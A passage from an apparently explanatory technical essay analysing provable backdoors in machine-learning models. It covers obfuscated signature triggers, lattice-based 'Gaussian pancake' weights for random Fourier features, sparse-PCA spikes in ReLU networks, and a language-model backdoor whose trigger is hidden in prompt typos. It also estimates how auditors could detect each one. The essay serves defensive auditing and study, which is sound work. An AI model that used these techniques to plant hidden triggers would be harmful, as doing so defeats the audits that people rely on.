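An auditor who has the weights can defeat all of these versions by finding the verifier. Programmers sometimes protect code by obfuscating it, which means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but readers can't understand it. Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond its answers to queries, so a white-box tester would learn no more than a black-box one. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts, cryptographers proved that this ideal is unattainable in general and proposed a weaker one, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

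An indistinguishability obfuscator takes a security parameter λ and a Boolean circuit C, which is a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It must satisfy two conditions:

- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as C on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, then no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than negligible advantage in λ.

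An obfuscator with no time limit can search through all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and return the first in alphabetical order, so two equivalent circuits yield the same result. Doing this efficiently is difficult, and Kalavasis and colleagues assume an obfuscator whose running time is polynomial in λ and the number of gates.

Obfuscating the signature backdoor is not enough by itself, because the honest and backdoored circuits give different outputs on triggers. The second condition therefore doesn't apply to them, however rare the triggers are. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation and concluded that iO's guarantees were too weak for white-box undetectability. They left open whether any natural training procedure admits a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

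Kalavasis and colleagues get around the obstacle with a pseudorandom generator, a function PRG that stretches a random seed of λ₁ bits into 2λ₁ bits that no efficient tester can distinguish from truly random ones. Snoogle draws a secret seed s* and stores PRG(s*) in the circuit. The backdoor opens only if the low-order bits of the input contain a seed that PRG maps to the stored value, together with a valid signature on the high-order bits. In outline, the proof goes from the backdoored circuit to the honest one in two steps:

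1. Replace the stored value PRG(s*) with a truly random string r of 2λ₁ bits. A tester who noticed the change could distinguish the generator's output from random bits.
2. PRG has at most 2^λ₁ outputs among 2^(2λ₁) possible strings, so r is one of them with probability at most 2^(-λ₁). If it isn't, no input can open the backdoor, and the circuit computes the same function as the honest one. The second condition on iO now applies, so the obfuscated versions look alike.

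Adding up the steps, the auditor's advantage is at most

ε_PRG + 2^(-λ₁) + ε_iO,

where ε_PRG and ε_iO are the best advantages against the generator and the obfuscator. Kalavasis and colleagues state the bound as negl(λ₃) + negl(λ₁), although the theorem's parameters are λ, λ₁ and λ₂. By this argument λ₃ should be λ, the obfuscator's own parameter. The signature length λ₂ doesn't appear because the signature serves only non-replicability. Without it, one triggered input would reveal the seed.

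The auditor now has two security parameters to consider, λ₁ and λ. The input limits λ₁, since the seed and the signature must both fit in its low-order bits. A 128-bit seed and an Ed25519 signature take 640 bits, which fit into the lowest bits of a 784-pixel image. The bank's form, treated as five numbers, would need 128 extra binary digits in each field. Kalavasis and colleagues allow this because their inputs are real numbers with as many digits as the attacker likes, so the change to the input can be arbitrarily small. An actual form stores far fewer digits. The input places no such limit on λ, but obfuscation requires more computation as λ grows.

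### Why honest models need obfuscation too

The proof ends at an obfuscated honest circuit, so honest trainers also obfuscate in the baseline of Kalavasis and colleagues. These trainers convert the finished network into a Boolean circuit at a fixed numerical precision, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. Snoogle follows the same steps but adds the backdoor just before obfuscation.

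Honest trainers must also pad their circuits with idle gates to match whatever Snoogle would add, because iO protects only circuits of equal size. For a classifier, Snoogle would add a generator and a signature verifier. But Kalavasis and colleagues also treat language models, where a triggered prompt switches to a complete second model with malicious behaviour. The honest circuit would then need enough idle gates for another language model, though an honest trainer would have no use for them.

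Their language-model backdoor hides the seed in the wording of the prompt. They assume a method for doing this exists and suggest, as an illustration, encoding each bit as a typo or its absence. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would take 128 words. This version is replicable because it has no signature, and anyone who can decode one triggered prompt learns the seed.

### How practical obfuscation is

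Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", mainly because nobody can yet obfuscate a program of useful size with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). *Idea* (2015) benchmarked an implementation of an early iO candidate and found it "far away from being practical". In *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*, Halevi and colleagues later had to leave out part of a construction's protection to make it run, which limited them to programs that read each input bit only once.

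According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one early line of iO constructions turned a program of size s into one of size about s^10.92, and later work reduced this to s^5. A simple digit classifier with one weight for each of 784 pixels and ten digits has 7,840 weights. If it needed only one gate per weight, s^5 would be about 3 × 10^19, before any constant factor. Jain, Lin and Sahai later constructed iO for all circuits from well-founded assumptions, so iO exists if those assumptions hold. It remains impractical because their construction's overhead is a general polynomial and not close to linear.

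Diamond iO, a recent lattice-based design, replaces a recursive use of encryption, the most computationally demanding part of earlier constructions, with simpler matrix operations. In *Hello, World*, its developers, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), announced "the first signs of practical iO", but the podcast Zero Knowledge, introducing an episode about the project, described iO as "still far from being truly practical". The design also relies on new assumptions about lattices. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists another recent candidate among those meant to resist quantum computers, and that candidate also depends on a newly proposed lattice problem. Estimates in bits of security come from years of attempted attacks, and problems this new have had few. An auditor therefore can't put a number on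 ε_iO with nearly the confidence that Ed25519 allows. The same computational demands and security doubts apply where theorists use iO to defeat detectors that inspect inputs at run time.

In a roadmap from the first half of 2026, PSE, which publishes the Diamond iO work, planned to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of that year. PSE described this goal as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale", meaning for programs too large to replace with a list of all their outputs. The seed and signature in the example above take up 640 input bits, not counting the image's pixels.

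## Input dimension: backdoors built on lattice problems

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor for models built on random Fourier features. It needs no obfuscator because it adds no machinery that an auditor could recognise in the weights. Snoogle runs the unmodified training program on unmodified data and cheats only when it draws the random numbers for the first layer. How hard the backdoor is to detect depends on the number of inputs to the model, D, which Snoogle doesn't control. The construction derives a smaller number, d, from D.

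### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. The trainer draws m vectors g_1, …, g_m, each with D independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1, and m random numbers b_1, …, b_m between 0 and 1. Feature number i is

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)),

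where ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The trainer then fits one weight w_i per feature, and the classifier returns the sign of w_1φ_1(x) + … + w_mφ_m(x). Training never changes the vectors g_i.

The width m has to grow in proportion to D·log(D/(εδ))/ε² for the features to approximate the intended similarity measure to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If D = 784, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the constant of proportionality is 1, m is about a million.

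In this construction the backdoor key bk is a vector with D entries, and Activate returns x + bk. Adding bk to the input adds 2π⟨g_i, bk⟩ to the angle of feature i. If ⟨g_i, bk⟩ is a half-integer such as 0.5 or −1.5, the added angle is an odd multiple of π, which negates the feature because it is a cosine. If this holds for every i, the weighted sum changes sign whatever weights the trainer has learned, and the label flips.

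With honest weights, ⟨g_i, bk⟩ has a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is the length of bk, so its values don't cluster at half-integers. Snoogle instead draws each g_i from a "Gaussian pancakes" distribution, which looks Gaussian in every direction except that of bk, where it concentrates in thin layers at the half-integers. Anyone who knows bk can confirm the backdoor with a few inner products. Anyone who sees an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other to get bk, so the backdoor is fully replicable. An auditor with only the weights has to find the direction of bk.

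### Continuous Learning With Errors

Learning With Errors (LWE), on which much of lattice-based cryptography rests, asks for a secret vector given many linear equations in its entries modulo a whole number q, each with a small random error. Without the errors, ordinary elimination would solve it. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. In their problem, CLWE, the solver sees many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of d Gaussian numbers. Either every z is a random number between 0 and 1, or

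z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e mod 1,

where u is a secret direction, γ is a frequency, e is a Gaussian error of size β, and "mod 1" discards the whole-number part. The solver has to tell which.

In the homogeneous version, the solver receives only the vectors y for which z is near 0. These vectors lie in layers perpendicular to u, about 1/γ apart and about β/γ thick. Goldwasser and colleagues instead keep the vectors for which z is near 1/2 and set bk = γu, so the trigger has length γ.

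Bruna and colleagues prove that if γ is at least 2√d and γ/β is at most a polynomial in d, an efficient algorithm for CLWE yields an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice of dimension d. This is a worst-case guarantee, since a solver that succeeds on typical random CLWE samples would give an algorithm for even the hardest lattice.

Their proof starts with a lattice L and a point t close to a point v of the dual lattice, which is the set of points whose inner product with every point of L is a whole number. Let w = t − v. For any y in L, ⟨y, t⟩ and ⟨y, w⟩ differ by the whole number ⟨y, v⟩, so they agree mod 1. Adding Gaussian noise turns the pairs (y, ⟨y, t⟩ mod 1) into CLWE samples whose secret direction is that of w. Someone who can solve CLWE can therefore find w, and then v = t − w. A quantum procedure uses this ability to produce shorter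 and shorter vectors of L. Each round loses a factor of √d, and the condition γ ≥ 2√d makes up for the loss.

The condition is nearly the best possible. For γ well below √d, Bruna and colleagues give a test that only computes the samples' covariance matrix and takes time exp(O(γ²)). Since γ is also the length of the trigger, a shorter trigger limits how hard the backdoor can be to find. The two papers scale their Gaussians differently (Bruna and colleagues use variance 1/(2π)), so the γ of Goldwasser and colleagues is about 2.5 times what the hardness theorem requires.

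### Theorem 6.3 and the hidden dimension

A key that changed all D inputs would need a length of 2√D. For 784 pixels that is 56, twice the √D = 28 that Goldwasser and colleagues quote for natural adversarial examples. They therefore make the key sparse. Snoogle picks d of the D inputs at random, where d is about D^(1/c) for a whole number c. It draws a pancake distribution of dimension d for those inputs and fills the rest of each g_i with independent Gaussian numbers.

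Their Lemma 6.2 lists the properties of the result. For any constants b and c,

- the key has at most D^(1/c) nonzero entries and length 2D^(1/(2c));
- each ⟨g_i, bk⟩ lies within D^(-b) of a half-integer, except with negligible probability;
- no efficient tester can tell the vectors g_i from honest Gaussian ones with more than negligible advantage, if the lattice assumption below holds.

Theorem 6.3 concludes that Backdoor and Activate form a white-box undetectable backdoor for random Fourier features, with a trigger that changes at most D^(1/c) inputs by a total distance of 2D^(1/(2c)). It has three conditions:

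- At least one of two lattice problems is hard for every polynomial-time quantum algorithm. One problem is to decide whether a lattice's shortest vector is shorter than a given length or longer by a polynomial factor. The other is to find a full set of independent vectors that are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.
- The trained weights have total length 1, and for every valid input the weighted sum of the features is at least m^(-a) away from zero, for some constant a.
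- The numbers D, 1/ε and log(1/δ) are polynomially related, meaning that each is at most a polynomial in the others.

The last condition keeps m polynomial in D, so that some power of D exceeds any given power of m. It constrains the family of models as a whole but not any single model, because any three numbers, such as 784, 10 and 4.6, belong to some polynomially related family.

The proof of undetectability is a reduction. Suppose a tester recognises backdoored models with D inputs. A solver for the pancake problem in dimension d can place the entries of the given vectors at d random positions among D, fill the other positions with Gaussian noise, train a classifier on top of the resulting vectors, and run the tester. The solver has the same advantage as the tester, but the proof relies on the problem being hard in dimension d, not D. This makes no difference asymptotically, but it makes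 a large difference at a fixed size.

| Inputs D | Hidden dimension d for c = 2 | Length of trigger | Hidden dimension d for c = 3 | Length of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 | 10.6 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 3,072 | 55 | 14.9 | 15 | 7.6 |
| 150,528 | 388 | 39.4 | 53 | 14.6 |

For the bank's five-field form, c = 2 gives a hidden dimension of about two.

The lengths in the table also cause a practical problem. A key of length 2√d with d nonzero entries changes d pixels by about 2 each on average, whatever d is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the triggered image is outside the valid range. If they run from 0 to 255, a change of 2 is hard to see, but changing one pixel by one grey level moves a typical feature through about a whole cycle. The features therefore carry almost no information about which images resemble each other.

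### Comparison with lattice cryptography

ML-KEM, the lattice-based encryption scheme that NIST standardized in 2024, uses secrets of 512, 768 or 1,024 numbers. Researchers had reached dimension 180 by 2021 in a public contest to find nearly shortest vectors in random lattices. Five of the six hidden dimensions in the table are below 60, and the sixth, 388, is below the 512 used in the smallest version of ML-KEM.

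These numbers don't measure quite the same thing. An attack on ML-KEM-512 works with a lattice of roughly twice that dimension, so 388 in the table isn't directly comparable with 180 in the contest. The contest also requires a vector within about 5% of the expected shortest length, while the backdoor's proof relies on a much looser approximation, which is easier to find. But the hidden dimension measures only what the proof guarantees. The auditor doesn't know which inputs the key touches, and there are about 3 × 10^20 ways to choose nine out of 784, so the auditor's actual problem lies somewhere between dimension d and dimension D.

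The guarantee is weaker still if the reduction must be classical rather than quantum. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) contains a classical reduction from worst-case lattice problems to CLWE, but it starts from lattices of dimension only about √d, which is roughly 20 for d = 388 and 5 for d = 28.

The size of the error matters as much as the dimension. In Bruna and colleagues' analogy, β corresponds to the LWE error divided by q. For ML-KEM-768 this ratio is about 1/3,329, or 3 × 10^(-4). The backdoor needs a smaller error because every ⟨g_i, bk⟩ must be close to a half-integer.

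### How close to a half-integer

Suppose that each ⟨g_i, bk⟩ is within τ of a half-integer. Each feature is then within 2πτ of its reversed value, because the slope of a cosine never exceeds 1. The weight vector has length 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the weighted sum is within 2πτ√m of its reversed value. The label must flip if this bound is less than the margin m^(-a). Goldwasser and colleagues drop the factor of 2π, which makes no difference asymptotically, and set τ = D^(-b) with b > a + 10.

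With a = 1, the smallest whole number b that qualifies is 12. At D = 784, this makes τ equal to 784^(-12), or about 2 × 10^(-35). Most scientific software stores numbers in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. ⟨g_i, bk⟩ is typically around 10, so rounding the weights to double precision shifts it by about 10^(-15). Both honest and backdoored models would need about 116 binary digits after the point to reach a precision of 2 × 10^(-35).

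The argument needs much less than this. Solving for τ gives

τ < m^(-(a + 1/2))/(2π).

For a = 1 and m = 784, the limit is about 7 × 10^(-6). For a million features it is about 1.6 × 10^(-10), which double precision can still represent.

The condition b > a + 10 is also not always enough. If the accuracy target ε is around 1/D, then m is around D³ and the argument needs b > 3a + 3/2. With a = 5, that rules out b = 16, which the stated rule allows. The theorem still holds because b can be any constant, so Snoogle can choose a larger one. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, also remark that the choice of b is "not carefully justified". In their tests with 1,200 features and 64 inputs, of which the key affected ten, the trigger flipped between 83% and 87% of predictions at τ = 0.1 and at least 99.8% at τ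 = 0.001. A random fake key flipped about half, which is consistent with the finding that this backdoor gives its holder no exclusive power.

Rounding the weights doesn't make the backdoor easier to detect, because an auditor with unrounded weights could round them and run any test that works on rounded ones. A smaller τ puts the backdoor's secrecy at risk, because the error β must be smaller than τ and the hardness of CLWE depends on that error.

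### The lattice problem behind the proof

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) restate the hardness theorem with its approximation factor in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*. Solving CLWE in dimension d with error β is at least as hard as finding, in any d-dimensional lattice, a vector within a factor of O(d/β) of the shortest. A smaller β loosens the approximation, which makes the lattice problem easier.

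The standard algorithm for loose approximations is LLL (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász), which repeatedly replaces the vectors that generate a lattice with shorter ones. It runs in polynomial time and always comes within a factor of about 2^(d/2) of the optimum. Cryptographers can therefore rely on the lattice problem only if its approximation factor is well below what LLL achieves. The next table compares the two factors, using τ in place of β and taking the constant in O(d/β) to be 1. Since β is smaller than τ, the problem's true factors are larger than those shown.

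| Inputs D | Hidden dimension d | Factor at τ = D^(-12) | Factor at the largest τ that works for a = 1, m = D | Factor LLL guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 28 | 2^120 | 2^22 | 2^14 |
| 784 | 9 | 2^119 | 2^20 | 2^4.5 |
| 3,072 | 55 | 2^145 | 2^26 | 2^27.5 |
| 3,072 | 15 | 2^143 | 2^24 | 2^7.5 |
| 150,528 | 388 | 2^215 | 2^37 | 2^194 |
| 150,528 | 53 | 2^212 | 2^34 | 2^26.5 |

At the τ chosen in the proof, LLL is guaranteed to solve the lattice problem in every row. At the largest workable τ, the guarantee covers every row except those with dimensions 55 and 388. In dimension 55, an ordinary computer can find the exact shortest vector. In dimension 388, LLL does far better in practice than its guarantee: a common rule of thumb puts its typical approximation factor at about 1.02^d, which is 2^11 for d = 388. So the backdoor's proof does not rest on a hard lattice problem at any of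 these image sizes.

The theorem is still correct, because a polynomial in d eventually falls below 1.02^d. For c = 2 and τ = D^(-12), this happens when d is about 12,000, or about 140 million model inputs. Without the slack in b, it happens at about 2.5 million inputs, about 17 times as many as the largest image in the table has. Stronger algorithms than LLL would raise both numbers. They are estimates, for a particular construction, of the threshold N that the definition of "negligible" leaves unspecified.

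The reduction also takes a lot of computation. To turn CLWE samples into pancakes, Bruna and colleagues keep a sample only if its z falls within a narrow window, and the chance of keeping it is roughly the width of the window. With a width of 10^(-35), the reduction would need about 10^35 samples for each of the model's m vectors, or about 2^126 samples for 784 vectors. Even if nobody could solve CLWE in fewer than 2^126 steps, the reduction would not rule out a test that runs in a second. At τ = 7 × 10^(-6), the reduction needs only about 2^27 samples, which would be tolerable if the underlying problem were hard.

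### Attacks on the weights themselves

The reduction shows that CLWE is at least as hard as the lattice problem, and it may be much harder, so none of this proves that the auditor can find the backdoor. To judge the backdoor in a real model, the auditor has to consider attacks on the weights.

Tests based on averages fail even in small dimensions. For d = 9, the pancakes lie a sixth of a standard deviation apart, and by Bruna and colleagues' formula their variance along the secret direction differs from a Gaussian's by roughly one part in 10^305. No real model has enough weights to reveal such a difference. Regression with higher-degree polynomials does no better here. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), it solves CLWE at an error of 0.001 with polynomials of degree O(γ²), and γ² is 36 for d = 9 and 112 for d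 = 28. Collins and colleagues found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models, but they used only statistical tests of the weights and outputs, on models with at most 128 inputs, and didn't try lattice reduction. They say they chose these sizes for convenience, not based on any hardness threshold.

Lattice reduction looks for exact structure, so it works better when errors are smaller. Bruna and colleagues show that LLL solves CLWE when there is no error, and that the argument extends to exponentially small errors. For the homogeneous version without errors, *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) gives an algorithm that recovers the secret direction from d + 1 samples. Song and colleagues treat a related problem in which the solver is given cos(2πγ⟨y, u⟩) plus a small error. They prove that LLL succeeds with d + 1 samples if this error is below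 about exp(−d³), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 28 that is about 10^(-9,500), so their theorem doesn't cover an error of 10^(-35).

Such proofs must allow for LLL's worst case, however. To see what an auditor could expect in practice, consider a simple test based on Bruna and colleagues' idea. The auditor looks for whole numbers c_1, …, c_N, not all zero, that make the combination

y = c_1g_1 + … + c_Ng_N

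very close to zero. In a backdoored model each ⟨g_i, bk⟩ is a half-integer plus a small error. So ⟨y, bk⟩ is a whole number, plus half of c_1 + … + c_N, plus the errors multiplied by the c_i. But ⟨y, bk⟩ must also be nearly zero, because y is. If the multiplied errors are small too, the sum c_1 + … + c_N has to be even. In an honest model it should be odd about half the time. If the auditor found 20 unrelated combinations and every sum was even, an honest model would be a very unlikely explanation.

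LLL can search for these combinations, but the coefficients c_i it finds are large and magnify the errors. By the 1.02^n rule of thumb, where n is the dimension of the lattice that LLL works on, the best choice for a model with 784 inputs is to combine about 1,700 of the vectors g_i, which gives coefficients of about 30 digits. Errors of 10^(-35) would grow to at most about a thousandth, so the test should work, even without knowing which inputs the key touches. The computation would be heavy. Song and colleagues quote a running time for LLL that grows with the sixth power of the dimension, and the running time of a floating-point version still grows faster than the fifth power. But the test runs in polynomial time, and it would catch the backdoor with the parameters that the backdoor's own proof prescribes.

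Rounding helps Snoogle. If the model stores its weights in double precision, the rounding errors are about 10^(-15), which is too large to use with 30-digit coefficients. The auditor would then need an algorithm that comes within a factor of about 1.01^n, which stronger "block" versions of LLL can do with much more computation. In single precision, which many neural networks use, the errors are around 10^(-7), and the auditor would need a factor of about 1.004^n, which is far beyond any known computation.

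At c = 3, the key uses only nine of the 784 inputs, so the auditor can also test random subsets of them. A random quarter of the inputs contains all nine about once in 300,000 tries. For each try, the auditor keeps only those 196 inputs and runs the same test on a much smaller lattice, where an algorithm slightly stronger than LLL is enough even for single-precision weights. An ordinary computing cluster can do a few hundred thousand such runs. At c = 2, the key uses 28 inputs, and the chance that a random quarter contains them all is below 2^(-56), so this shortcut fails.

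### "No efficient test" for a 784-pixel image

For a model with 784 inputs, whether an auditor can find the key depends on two choices that disappear in the asymptotic statement, the number c and the precision of the weights. By these estimates, an auditor can find the nine-input key at any of the precisions considered. LLL can find the 28-input key if the weights have at least 116 binary digits, and stronger lattice reduction may find it in double precision. In single precision the 28-input key seems safe from both attacks, but this doesn't rule out other attacks, and Theorem 6.3 adds no assurance at this size.

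The estimates are rough because they assume that LLL behaves on these lattices as it typically does on random ones. ML-KEM's parameters come with detailed calculations of how much computation every known attack needs, but research on CLWE has been almost entirely asymptotic, so an auditor has no comparable figures to look up. For larger images, with 150,528 inputs and c = 2, the same test would need a lattice with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where neither the rule of thumb nor existing software is much use. An auditor of such a model has no practical test for this backdoor, though Snoogle has no proof that none exists.

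## Dimension and sparsity: backdoors built on sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second white-box backdoor, for random ReLU networks. As in the first backdoor, Snoogle cheats only when drawing the first-layer weights, and the key is a secret direction in the space of inputs. But here the weights are slightly more spread out along the secret direction than along any other, instead of forming layers along it. Whether an auditor can notice the extra spread depends on four numbers together, so the number of inputs alone is a poor measure of security.

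### Sparse PCA detection

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of data points varies most. Sparse PCA looks for such a direction among those that involve only a few coordinates. In the detection version of the problem, a tester receives t vectors with d entries each and has to decide between two cases:

- In the clean case, all entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
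- In the spiked case, the variance is 1 + θ along a secret unit vector v with only k nonzero entries, and still 1 in every direction perpendicular to v.

The covariance is I in the clean case and I + θvvᵀ in the spiked case. In a network, each vector holds the weights from the d inputs to one neuron, and t is the number of neurons.

The simplest test computes the variance of each coordinate separately. If the nonzero entries of v have equal size, k of the coordinates have variance 1 + θ/k. An estimate from t samples has a standard deviation of about √(2/t), so the test starts to work when θ is somewhat larger than k/√t. With d = t = 4,096, k = 8 and θ = 1, the eight coordinates have variance 1.125, which is 5.7 standard deviations above 1. Chance fluctuations among the other 4,088 rarely exceed 4.5 standard deviations, so most of the eight stand out. With d = t = 512, k = 22 and the same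 θ, the variance is only 1.045, less than one standard deviation above 1, so the 22 coordinates don't stand out from the rest.

Ordinary PCA, which ignores sparsity, works when θ exceeds √(d/t). A tester with unlimited time can do better by checking every set of k coordinates. Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, put the smallest θ that any test can detect at about √(k log d/t). For k up to about √t, the best known efficient tests need θ to be about k/√t. Between these two values, the data contain enough information to detect the spike, but no efficient test is known.

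Here, "detect" means telling the spiked case from the clean one with error rates that go to zero. A much cruder test, which adds up the squares of all td entries, has some advantage at any θ because the spike makes the vectors slightly longer. In the clean case the sum averages td with a standard deviation of √(2td), and the spike raises the average by tθ. When this shift is small, the advantage is about 0.28·θ·√(t/d). The table shows the supposedly hard range of θ for t = d and k ≈ √d, with natural logarithms and all unknown constants set to 1.

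| d = t | k | Hard range of θ | Advantage from adding squares | Possible sets of k coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 22 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 2^127 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 0.36 to 1.0 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 2^471 |
| 150,528 | 387 | 0.18 to 1.0 | 0.05 to 0.28 | 2^3,881 |

At d = 512, the top of the hard range is less than twice the bottom, and an auditor who sums the squared weights gets an advantage of at least 0.15 anywhere in that range. Snoogle could hide the excess in this sum by shrinking all the weights a little, but the inner products between weight vectors would still carry a signal, though a weaker one.

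### Planted clique

The main evidence that no efficient test works in the hard range comes from the planted clique problem. In a random network of N nodes, each pair is connected independently with probability 1/2. The tester must decide whether the network was left alone or whether K of its nodes were then all connected to one another to form a clique. The largest clique that arises by chance has roughly 2 log2 N nodes. According to *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012), if K is above that size, the planted clique is almost surely the only one with K nodes. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the clique if K grows more slowly than √N.

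Sparse PCA is connected to clique detection through the covariance matrix. In the spiked case, the k secret coordinates are all correlated with one another and the rest are uncorrelated, so the correlated pairs form a clique. Earlier reductions turned each row of the graph's adjacency matrix into one sample, which lost part of this structure. Brennan and Bresler instead turn the whole matrix into a covariance matrix and draw samples that fit it. An efficient sparse PCA test that worked far below k/√t would therefore detect cliques that no efficient algorithm can detect if the conjecture holds.

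The strongest theorem needs only a weak form of the planted clique conjecture. For any α up to 1/2, if planted clique is hard for K up to about N^α, then sparse PCA is hard up to about k/√t, provided k is at most of order t^(α/3). At α = 1/2 and t = 512, t^(α/3) is 2.8. With d = 512, a key with three nonzero entries leaves about 22 million sets to check, which a computer can do quickly. A second theorem covers every k below √t for a slightly looser version of the problem, but it relies on the full conjecture.

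Planted clique is a weaker foundation than a signature scheme because a tester can search all sets of slightly more than 2 log2 N nodes in N^(O(log N)) time. This grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential.

Cliques close to √N in size are even easier to find. Suppose K = √N/4 and the tester guesses four members of the clique, then keeps only the nodes connected to all four. This leaves the rest of the clique but only about one in 16 of the other nodes. The remaining network has about N/16 nodes, and the square root of that is √N/4, which equals K. Ignoring constants, the clique is now large enough for efficient algorithms to find.

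For N = 512 there are about 3 × 10^9 sets of four nodes to try, which an ordinary computer can manage. But this example is too small to be meaningful, because the planted clique would have only about six members, and a random network with 512 nodes contains about 740 million cliques of six by chance. The planted clique's size, √N/4, doesn't exceed 2 log2 N, roughly the size of the largest chance clique, until N is about 12,000.

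At N = 16,384, the clique has 32 members, and there are about 3 × 10^15 sets of four nodes. Any four clique members will do, so about 8 × 10^10 random guesses are enough. Only one guess in 64 consists of four nodes that are all connected to each other, and the tester can discard the rest immediately, so a computing cluster could finish the search.

Planted clique is not a hard problem at N = 512 for any clique size K, because a network of 512 nodes contains about 2.4 billion cliques in total and a computer can list them all. The earlier reductions produce sparse PCA problems in which d and t are proportional to N, so they provide little evidence that a backdoor with d = 512 is undetectable. Sparse PCA might still be hard at that size for some other reason.

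### Direct attacks on sparse PCA

*Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that searches over sets of ℓ coordinates, where ℓ can be much smaller than k. With ℓ = 1 it is the coordinate-by-coordinate test above, and with ℓ = k it is the exhaustive search. When the signal-to-noise ratio θ√(t/d) is a constant below 1, ℓ needs to be only about k²/d, and the running time is roughly exp(k²/d).

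For d = 512 and k = 22, k²/d is 0.95, so the formula predicts that ℓ = 1 is about enough, even though there are 2^127 possible sets of 22 coordinates. The constants and logarithms the formula omits matter at this size, since the coordinate-by-coordinate test failed above at θ = 1. At a weaker signal-to-noise ratio of 1/2, ℓ rises to about four, which again means about 3 × 10^9 sets. An auditor who read 2^127 as 127 bits of security would therefore greatly overestimate how hard the backdoor is to detect.

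Ding and colleagues have evidence that nobody can do much better. They show that tests that are low-degree polynomials in the data fail when θ is below what their algorithm needs. Extending this to all algorithms requires a conjecture, which they state only informally, that low-degree polynomials do as well as any algorithm with a comparable running time.

Snoogle can make a signature-based backdoor more secure by choosing a longer key, but to do the same with sparse PCA, it must use a network with more inputs and keep θ in the range where the problem is hard.

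### The random-ReLU theorem

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network in Appendix A of Goldwasser and colleagues has m neurons, each of which computes ReLU(⟨g_i, x⟩) for a random weight vector g_i. The classifier averages these m values and answers "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold, and training adjusts only that threshold. An honest trainer draws the weights from the clean distribution, while Snoogle draws them from the spiked one. The trigger changes the input x to x + λv. Because Snoogle's weights vary more along v, this makes the positive values larger, while the ReLU discards the negative ones, so the average rises past the threshold. The trigger can only change a "no" to a "yes", so Snoogle could get a refused loan approved but not the reverse.

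Their Claim A.4 assumes that

- inputs have length 1;
- k = d^α for some α between 0 and 1/2;
- θ = O(1), meaning that θ stays below some constant as d grows;
- λ > 1/θ.

It concludes that the trigger changes at most k inputs by a total distance of λ, and that the backdoor is white-box undetectable if the planted clique conjecture holds. The undetectability depends on a lemma that Goldwasser and colleagues credit to Brennan and Bresler, in which m is proportional to d.

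The parameter choices are incompatible. When m = d, efficient tests start to work at θ = k/√m = d^(α − 1/2), which shrinks toward zero as d grows for any α below 1/2. A constant θ is therefore in the easy range. The example with eight visible coordinates meets the conditions on k and θ, with α = 1/4 and θ = 1. The condition θ = O(1) also allows θ to shrink as d grows, and the lemma is plausible if θ shrinks faster than d^(α − 1/2). But λ must exceed 1/θ, so the trigger then has to be longer than d^(1/2 − α). For d = 4,096 and α = 1/4, the trigger must be more than eight times as long as the input.

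Choosing α = 1/2, which the lemma permits, doesn't help much. To keep the advantage from adding squares below 0.01, Snoogle needs θ below about 0.036, which would make the trigger 28 times as long as the input. Goldwasser and colleagues do say they didn't try to optimize the construction and wanted to convey the intuition.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also notes that the auditor's advantage against this backdoor is o(1), which means it tends to zero, but is not negligible. The backdoor therefore doesn't meet the definition of undetectability that Goldwasser and colleagues use elsewhere. It can't meet that definition because the sum of squares gives the auditor an advantage of 0.28·θ·√(m/d). With m proportional to d, this is negligible only if θ is, and the trigger would then have to be longer than any polynomial in d.

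The network is also a poor classifier. Honest weights are distributed the same way in every direction, so the average is about 1/√(2π), or 0.40, for every input of length 1. With 512 neurons, it varies by only about 0.03 from input to input, and that variation comes from the random draw of the weights. Adding v with λ = θ = 1 raises the average to 0.69. But adding 1 to any single entry of the input raises it to about 0.56, which is also well past any threshold that separates ordinary inputs, so a customer can push an input past the threshold without Snoogle's key, as with random Fourier features.

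### A theorem for pre-trained image classifiers

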